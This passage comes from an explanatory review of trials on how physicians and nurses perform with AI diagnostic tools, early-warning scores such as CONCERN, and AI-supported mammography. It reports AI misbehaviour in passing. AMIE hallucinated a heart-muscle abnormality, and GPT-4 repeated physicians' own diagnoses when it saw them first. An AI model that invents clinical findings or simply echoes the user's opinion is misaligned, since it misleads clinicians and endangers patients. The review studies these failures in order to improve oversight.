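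The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional references. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the groups that used it. (The 90% in the paper's summary appears to be the median.) Most of the benefit came from preventing very low scores. The 75% came from the AI-second group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

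*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, the newest model in these trials, with 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists in France. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three. Physicians without AI were correct in 37.2% of cases, physicians with GPT-5 in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. The physicians without AI had no other references either, which probably made the AI look more helpful than it would be in a hospital.

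The last column below shows the clinicians' gain as a percentage of what they would have gained by adopting every AI answer. A figure above 100% would mean that clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

| Trial | Model | Clinicians alone | With AI | AI alone | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI-second | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
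| Everett and colleagues, AI-first | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The dermatology physicians who used CORA achieved about 71% of their possible gain. The cases and scoring differ too much to rank the results exactly, but the first three rows share the same cases and scoring method. The improvement across those rows probably comes more from the tool's design and physicians' growing familiarity with LLMs than from a better model, since GPT-4 alone did no better in the later trial.

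### Newer models and the case for AI alone

Newer models have been released since these trials. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even GPT-5 has successors. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on second opinions for difficult published cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every component, including safety and management. Another LLM, calibrated against physicians' ratings, did most of the scoring. No clinicians worked with the models, so the benchmark can't show whether clinicians would make more effective use of a better second opinion.

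As models improve, clinicians using AI must score higher to outperform AI alone. In an August 2026 *JAMA* article summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues predict that AI alone will probably soon do better at five cognitive tasks than physicians and AI working together under the physician's control. They expect AI to do some clinical work autonomously by 2030, but expect physical procedures to still need clinicians. These are forecasts, and much of nursing is physical work.

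Other evidence also suggests that the AI's scores may not carry over to real care. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical LLM studies in which LLMs outperformed people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

### Trials closer to real consultations

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists assessed the cases with or without AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Heart specialists then compared the two assessments of each patient without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. The specialists preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found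 clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones.

The cardiologists reported a hallucination by AMIE that was likely to matter clinically in seven patients' cases (6.5%). In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. AMIE also lacked the dates of some tests, and it treated two measurements of the same heart as contradictory. A cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had had treatment between them.

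Supporters of supervision hope for catches like these, but the 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. The trial also didn't score AMIE alone, so it is evidence for giving cardiologists the tool but doesn't show whether AMIE would have done better or worse without them.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses as the doctor and patient talk. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

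When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of physicians' first diagnoses matched it in consultations with AI, compared with 38.8% in consultations where the assistant ran unseen. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% figure, because some cases lead physicians and software to the same wrong diagnosis independently. The difference was not statistically significant. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

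### When the combination beats the better partner

Researchers have pooled hundreds of such comparisons, most of them outside medicine. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

*g* ≈ (average with AI − average of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of 7.5 points.

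Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The same researchers built a pipeline of AI agents that finds new studies and updates the analysis. The version of October 2026 in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI:

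| Comparison | Results pooled | *g* | If the standard deviation is 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | About 8 points better |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | About 5 points worse |

AI usually improved people's work, but people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The second result is based on less than a tenth of the data. It is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of the two solo scores in each experiment is partly due to luck.

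In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is probably because people who are better than the AI at a task can tell when its advice is worth taking, whereas people who are worse at it often overrule right answers when they have the final say. If this holds for nurses, their supervision should add most where they have information that the model lacks, as with the clammy, quiet patient on the surgical ward.

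*AutoAnalysis* found a larger gain over people alone when the AI was the stronger partner. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a strong AI can raise a clinician's score considerably and still leave it below the AI's own score.

Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task. This suggests looking for work a nurse and an AI system can divide, instead of having the nurse redo all of the system's work. But the researchers call these findings exploratory, and other features of the experiments might explain them. The results also varied widely between studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

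*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers only medicine, found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently outperform the LLM alone. The review also covers writing notes, which nurses do often. The quality of notes improved with LLMs, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

### An AI that takes the history

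Google's g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that may not give patients individual advice, is one attempt to divide the work. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and worked in four steps:

1. One part of the system interviews the patient by text, forms possible diagnoses, asks questions that might separate them, and summarises the answers so that the patient can correct them.
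2. Another part checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient, the system rewrites it, up to three times.
3. After the interview, the system writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan.
4. A physician reads the note, with the full transcript alongside, and edits it as needed. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

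The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation.

The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients. The actors went through each scenario with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career physicians, and with one clinician from a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients. g-AMIE and the clinicians all had to take the history by text, give no individual advice, and write a note and a draft message. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had done the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

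| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The nurse practitioners and physician assistants kept to the rules as well as g-AMIE did and were better at identifying suitable follow-up. But g-AMIE asked about more of the warning signs that examiners considered important (64%, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians).

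The last row matters most for the argument about supervision. Physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, but their edits to the other clinicians' notes tended to improve the diagnosis. On balance, review harmed the AI's work, as the break-even condition for supervision predicts when the first draft is more accurate.

Some of the 13 may reflect differences in style more than in judgement. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and raters may have marked down the shorter version. Physicians also added instructions to seek urgent care that the draft had left out, which could matter more to a patient than the order of a list of diagnoses. Even so, the raters judged that the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately in most cases.

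The comparison also put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Nurse practitioners don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and in this study they couldn't see or hear the patient. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities.

g-AMIE is supervised augmentation for the physician, who still makes the decision, but it could replace the nurse practitioner, because it does the interview and writes the note that she would otherwise have done. A hospital could therefore adopt g-AMIE, keep a human in the loop for every patient, and still need fewer nurses.

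### Explanations

Because clinicians both follow wrong advice and reject right advice, researchers have tried changing how the AI's answer is presented to them, for example by adding an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in.

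| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

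Radiologists over-relied on the AI by far the most when it listed five diagnoses, even though such a list resembles good clinical practice. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most, but it didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers than giving the diagnosis alone did.

Part of that gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. It still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. It is therefore uncertain whether the explanation itself helps the reader.

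Some explanations have changed clinicians' trust in AI without making their decisions safer. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In another experiment that year, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Judging before seeing the advice

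*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In the simplest version, the clinician has to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* favours this order, but the evidence for it is weak.

Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's assessment before making their own (AI-first) with physicians who saw it afterwards (AI-second). The AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall, but the difference was not significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. In the AI-second group, using the AI raised scores for those decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

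The AI-second order also had an unexpected fault, because GPT-4 often repeated the physician's own opinion. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of AI-second cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the physician's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software produce its answer before it receives the nurse's.

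Bentegeac and colleagues avoided this problem by showing physicians a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 after they had answered. Only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, though the 69 may include cases in which GPT-5 was right and could not have misled anyone. But when the physician was wrong and GPT-5 was right, physicians corrected only 85 of 178 answers. Answering first may make physicians more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong. The trial can't confirm this, because no group saw the suggestion first.

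Physicians' confidence was again a poor guide to whether the AI had improved their decisions. In both of Everett's groups, at least 96% of physicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, even though one group's scores for key decisions had fallen in 12 cases.

### Showing when the AI is unsure

A system can also show how likely it is to be wrong. In the trial with AI-trained physicians, the red, amber and green lights did this and raised scores. But advice given with low confidence can make even experts perform worse. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but using it did not help them on average because they gave its answers too little weight. It helped most when its confidence was high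 and the radiologist's was low. When the AI's confidence was low, its advice made the radiologists' readings worse.

Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. The AI would then replace clinicians for some patients, and if it was confident but wrong, no clinician would catch the error.

The second part could suit nurses without replacing any of them. Showing a risk score only when a nurse was unsure about a patient would avoid many needless interruptions. But a nurse who was wrongly sure that her patient was fine would never see the score.

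## Trials in clinics and hospitals

A risk score helps an unsure nurse most if it contains something she has not noticed. CONCERN, an early warning system from a research team led by nurses at Columbia University, instead uses signs of a nurse's worry to warn her colleagues. The team tested it on real patients in a randomised trial, which is rare. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 review that found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in all of healthcare.

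### From charting habits to a risk score

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on him more often, and write more about him, than the hospital requires. CONCERN turns these habits into a score in four steps:

1. The nurse charts as usual. The software counts what she records and when, rather than using the readings themselves. It registers, for example, that she took a pulse at an unusual hour, added a comment to an oxygen reading, withheld a scheduled drug or mentioned confusion in a note.
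2. A learned model, which the team developed from 217,166 earlier hospital stays, uses the last 24 hours of charting to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Deterioration here means cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency team call, a move to intensive care or death.
3. Every hour, the system converts that risk into green, yellow or red.
4. The colour appears on the patient list that nurses, physicians and other prescribers see when they log in. It doesn't interrupt anyone. Double-clicking it opens the reasons for the score.

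The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), set the thresholds so that 2–3% of patients would be rated red and 20–25% yellow. On a ward of 30, that means about one red patient and six or seven yellow ones.

The man on the surgical ward scores zero on Britain's chart because his vital signs are all normal. But his CONCERN score may rise if his nurse goes back at an odd hour to count his breathing again and writes a comment about it. Comments on oxygen readings were a strong signal for a similar reason. As a patient gets worse, a nurse can keep his reading normal by repeatedly turning up his oxygen, and she uses the comment to tell the physician.

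An earlier study, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021), compared CONCERN with two scores based on vital signs, the Modified and National Early Warning Scores. With all three in one statistical model, a red CONCERN score was associated with 6.7 times the hazard of deterioration, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 times for high scores on the other two. This supports the premise that nurses notice things that vital signs don't show.

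The team also says that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than the charts. This means that a red score is roughly as informative about events 48 hours away as a high chart score is about events 6 hours away. The extra warning for an individual patient could be much shorter.

### Fewer deaths and more intensive care

The trial took place in 74 hospital units, including 21 intensive care units, in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. A computer assigned half of the units to show the score and half to continue as usual. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The hospitals' rules for responding to a deteriorating patient were the same in both groups.

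| | Score shown | Usual care | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |

Cardiac arrests and 30-day readmissions did not differ significantly. The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its averages and adjusted ratio both give 8.6%. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in 2025. NEJM Clinician reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, which is one fewer death for every 250 patients treated, or closer to every 300 using the adjusted result.

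The rise in intensive care transfers suggests how the score may have saved lives, because teams that notice a problem sooner can move the patient sooner. It also complicates the mortality result, because Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. If a patient was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the researchers counted only the transfer.

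The score could therefore have reduced deaths partly by turning some of them into transfers. If the usual-care group had been as large as the group with the score, it would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. The units with the score had about 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. Even if all 58 extra patients had died later, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths. A count of every death in hospital would still be firmer evidence.

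The usual-care group also happened to include 12 of the 21 intensive care units. The analysis adjusted for time in intensive care, but with only 74 units to assign, the groups may have differed in other ways. The trial excluded patients who had asked not to be resuscitated, and its results may not apply to rural hospitals or to countries where nurses chart differently.

### When the signal is the nurse's own judgement

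In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the "CONCERN Early Warning System would not work without" nurses' decisions and expertise. This makes CONCERN an unusually clear case of augmentation, because a hospital that replaced its nurses would also lose the data the model needs.

The CONCERN trial is also some of the best evidence that patients benefit when the whole team can see a nurse's worry. Douw and colleagues had found in 2015 that this benefit was unclear. But the trial doesn't show that a learned model is needed to achieve it. A hospital could instead ask nurses to press a button when they are worried. The CONCERN team argues that existing worry scores of this kind add to nurses' charting, but the trial had no group that used one.

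A red icon doesn't give the nurse an independent second opinion, because her own checks can raise the score. Suppose she checks a patient twice in an hour because he seems quiet, and his score turns yellow. She may take this as confirmation and check him more often, which could turn the score red even though his condition hasn't changed. The score is more informative for a physician who hasn't seen the patient since morning, or for the nurse on the next shift.

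A green icon is even easier to misread. A nurse who has overlooked a patient's decline will probably have charted no more than usual, so the score may stay green. A physician who sees it might then be reassured because of the nurse's mistake, which the system ought to correct.

Anything that changes how nurses chart could also weaken the signal. A nurse with eight patients may be worried about one of them and have no time to write a comment. Rossetti and colleagues found a benefit even though hospitals were short of staff during the pandemic, so the model can tolerate some missing documentation. Automated charting might be a bigger problem, because the model relies on nurses' choices about when to measure and what to write. If a sensor takes the pulse every five minutes and software drafts the notes, the nurse no longer makes those choices, and the automated charting may undermine the model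 in a hospital that buys both.

### Alerts that changed little

Earlier trials of deterioration alerts had less encouraging results. Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration*, tested an algorithm on eight general wards between 2007 and 2011. According to *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of such tools, the study covered 19,116 patients, and the alerts went to the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific for death and intensive care transfer, but patients whose alerts reached the nurse manager were as likely to die or move to intensive care as those whose alerts did not.

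*A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested sending alerts to a rapid response team at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts were sent to the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden.

Several things could explain why CONCERN did better. It alerted everyone caring for the patient instead of one manager or team, and it used information that physicians often miss. An algorithm's warning to a manager adds nothing if the patient's nurse already knows he is getting worse. CONCERN was also a much larger trial than the one at Barnes-Jewish, and hospital care had changed in the decade between them. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

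In a 2015 study of pager alerts, intensive care transfers rose and deaths fell on one of two wards after the alerts began, a pattern similar to CONCERN's. Patients on that ward were older and sicker than those on the other, where deaths did not change. The study compared each ward with its own past, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the results.

The simpler fixed charts have not clearly reduced deaths in poorer countries either. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* reviewed five studies, none of which found a significant difference in mortality. A chart can only prompt a response if the hospital has staff to act and a bed to move the patient to.

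### Dropping the second reader

These alerts all supplemented clinicians' work, whereas in Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, AI took over part of it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to that standard or to AI-supported reading, in which software rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

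Radiologists made about 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group, or about 112 for every 100 women instead of 200. A radiologist still read every mammogram, with the AI's score in view and suspicious areas marked in the riskier images. About 12 of every 100 women had a second reading, and the AI replaced the second radiologist for the other 88.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

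| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, so they include cancers that the readers missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading met the standard narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was just below the 20% limit.

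The breast cancer screening trial found 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial shows that dropping most second readings did not cause a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not establish that doing so caused a fall.

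The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. The 80.5% sensitivity with AI means that screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 cancers per 1,000 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman.

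*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers detected were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

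In the eye-tracking study of automation bias, British screening readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed than they did when reading without AI. The Swedish radiologists in MASAI may have made the same kind of mistake, but if they did, the extra cancers that the AI helped them find outnumbered the ones they missed because of it.

The remaining risk is greatest for women whose cancers get a low score. In Norwegian screening records, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers screening had found. Under the Swedish rule, detecting each of the other 13% would have depended on one radiologist who had seen a more reassuring score. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

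In another Swedish study, radiologists saw the AI's opinion only after giving their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how any examination above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that one radiologist plus AI performed about as well as two radiologists and reduced false positives. Fredrik Strand, the senior author, concluded that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads".

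The closest parallel in nursing is software that takes over the second check of a high-risk drug. The Swedish study suggests that the software should check the dose without showing the nurse its answer. The software has access to the order, the label and the dose, much as a mammogram contains most of what a radiologist needs. It lacks comparably complete information about a patient on a ward, so MASAI gives little support for dropping one of two nurses who observe the patient.

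### Screening with no specialist

In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous AI system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No specialist checked the results at the clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed for FDA approval.

Suppose a clinic uses this system to screen 1,000 people, of whom 200 (an invented figure) have the disease. The system would flag about 174 of them and miss 26. It would also flag about 74 healthy people. If everyone flagged sees an eye specialist, the specialist can examine and reassure those 74. But nobody would look again at the photographs of the 26 missed patients until their next screening, and some of these patients could lose sight in the meantime.

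Whether missing 26 of the 200 people is acceptable depends on the alternative. A specialist who reads every photograph might find some of the 26, but if the clinic has no specialist, all 200 could go undiagnosed. The trial compared the system's results with the correct diagnoses but did not follow two groups of patients to compare how many kept their sight.

The retinopathy system decides only whether to refer the patient, whereas a telephone agent that calls people after surgery has to recognise bleeding, infection, confusion and problems that nobody anticipated. The retinopathy result therefore supports replacing a specialist's reading of one kind of image, but it is little evidence for or against leaving such an agent unsupervised.

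### A chatbot before the consultation

LLMs have reached real patients more recently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. PreA, which ran on a small version of GPT-4, interviewed each patient and wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

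The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds on the brief report for other patients, so they saved 1.09 minutes per patient in total, or about 24%. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total interview time increased.

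Patients who used PreA found specialists easier to communicate with and rated them as more attentive. The patients knew they had used it, which may have affected their ratings. Specialists in the trial saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but they were not randomly assigned to take part.

Staff help made no significant difference to any of the main results. This matters for nurses because a hospital might ask them to help patients with a new system. Tao and colleagues take the finding as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously. That is reasonable for the interview, but a specialist still saw every patient a few minutes later.

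Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that the specialists had copied PreA's reasoning. They trained a classifier to tell whether a specialist's notes came from a consultation with PreA or without it. If specialists had pasted in the chatbot's conclusions, the two sets of notes should have looked different. The classifier did little better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Separate comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders and treatment also found no significant difference.

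The researchers call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of PreA's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out automation bias. If a specialist accepted a wrong diagnosis from PreA and wrote it down in her usual style, her note would look like any other. If this happened in one case in 30, the classifier would probably miss it.

The specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In most of the remaining cases, the notes had no diagnosis to compare. When they did, the specialist agreed with PreA at least 92% of the time. Because the specialists read PreA's report first, this could mean either that PreA was usually right or that they tended to defer to it. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most useful features, which suggests that many of them took the suggestions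 into account.

A stronger test would compare the specialists' diagnoses only in cases where PreA was wrong with those for similar patients who had not used it. The researchers would need an independent diagnosis for every patient, which is hard to obtain in a busy clinic where consultations last three minutes.

### A physician watching every conversation

Google's AMIE had much closer supervision in its first clinic study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary.

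A physician watched each conversation live over a shared screen. The physician had to stop it if they feared the patient might harm themselves or someone else, if AMIE was causing the patient serious distress, if they saw a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected anything AMIE had got wrong.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. With 100 patients, however, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, or 12 a day for an agent that makes 400 daily calls. Pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care might have been more likely to need a stop, but the study excluded them, along with people who had only a phone to type on.

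Errors may still have occurred even though no conversation was stopped, because the supervisor could wait until the end to correct less serious mistakes. These corrections protected the patients, so the study can't show what patients would have done if they had gone home believing a mistake. The arrangement also took more clinical time than it saved, since a physician attended the whole conversation and another clinician then saw the patient.

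AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' on overall quality and safety, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient. They had also received AMIE's list before the visit, so the study did not compare AMIE with clinicians working without it. The list could have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers used to score AMIE.

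Nurse practitioners, who treat patients at this practice without a physician's oversight, were among the clinicians eligible to take part. They received AMIE's work, whereas in the g-AMIE experiment nurse practitioners did the same interviews as the AI. All the supervisors were physicians, so neither study shows how well a nurse would supervise.

### Why outcomes don't reveal the decisions

Only a few of these trials measured whether patients lived or died. MASAI measured cancers, PreA mainly measured minutes and ratings, and the AMIE study was too small and had no comparison group. Trials that measure deaths have to be very large. In CONCERN, fewer than 1 in 100 patients died, and detecting the difference in deaths took more than 60,000 hospital stays.

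Even a clear result on deaths doesn't show what part the nurse played. For an alert to save a patient, a nurse or physician has to see it, believe it and act on it, and the treatment has to work. When the nurse manager's alerts made no difference, she may have ignored them, or she may have acted promptly for patients whom nobody could have saved. The death rate would be the same in either case, but the hospital would need better training in the first and a different system in the second.

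CONCERN has the same gap, although its result was good. The rise in transfers shows that somebody acted, but not who. Physicians may have responded to the icon themselves, or nurses may have found it easier to get a physician's attention with a red icon on the screen. The outcomes also don't show how often staff acted on a red icon for a patient who was fine.

Asking nurses to write down what they thought before and after each alert would probably make them think harder about it, so the trial would test the effect of the writing as well as the software. Trials of ordinary care usually avoid adding tasks like this for that reason.

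Hidden alerts can get around this problem. If the software runs silently on the comparison wards, as it did at Barnes-Jewish, researchers can find patients there who would have had the same alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff move 80 of 1,000 patients with a false alert to intensive care when they can see the alert, and 50 of 1,000 when they can't. The visible alerts would then have caused about 30 needless transfers per 1,000 patients, a direct measure of over-reliance in real care.

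The same comparison works for errors of omission. Suppose a system fails to flag 100 deteriorating patients. If nurses recognise 70 of them when the system's output is hidden, but only 60 when they can see that it has flagged nothing, the absence of a flag accounts for the 10 additional misses. CONCERN would be harder to study this way, because nurses who see its score may chart differently and so change the score.

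Trials also test one version of a system for a limited time. The radiologists in MASAI used software that already has a successor, and PreA's model is several generations old. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, AI prompts raised the share in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial compared examinations with and without the prompts, so it could not show whether doctors who use them every day become worse at finding growths unaided, as one later study suggests they do.

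## Records of systems in daily use

Trials test a system for a limited time, but hospital software can record how staff use it for as long as it runs. When an alert appears, the electronic record can store the time, who saw it, which button they pressed and how long they took to act. If the software drafts a message, the record can keep both the draft and the version the nurse sent. These logs cover thousands of real decisions by people who are not thinking about an experiment. But the alerts are not randomly assigned, and the logs don't record which alerts were right.

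### What a click can mean

The override rate is the easiest figure to take from a log, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians rejected the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Primary care clinicians overrode 742 of them (59.6%), and in 650 of those overrides (88%) the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A supervisor should check advice in these ways, but the log doesn't record whether the clinicians did.

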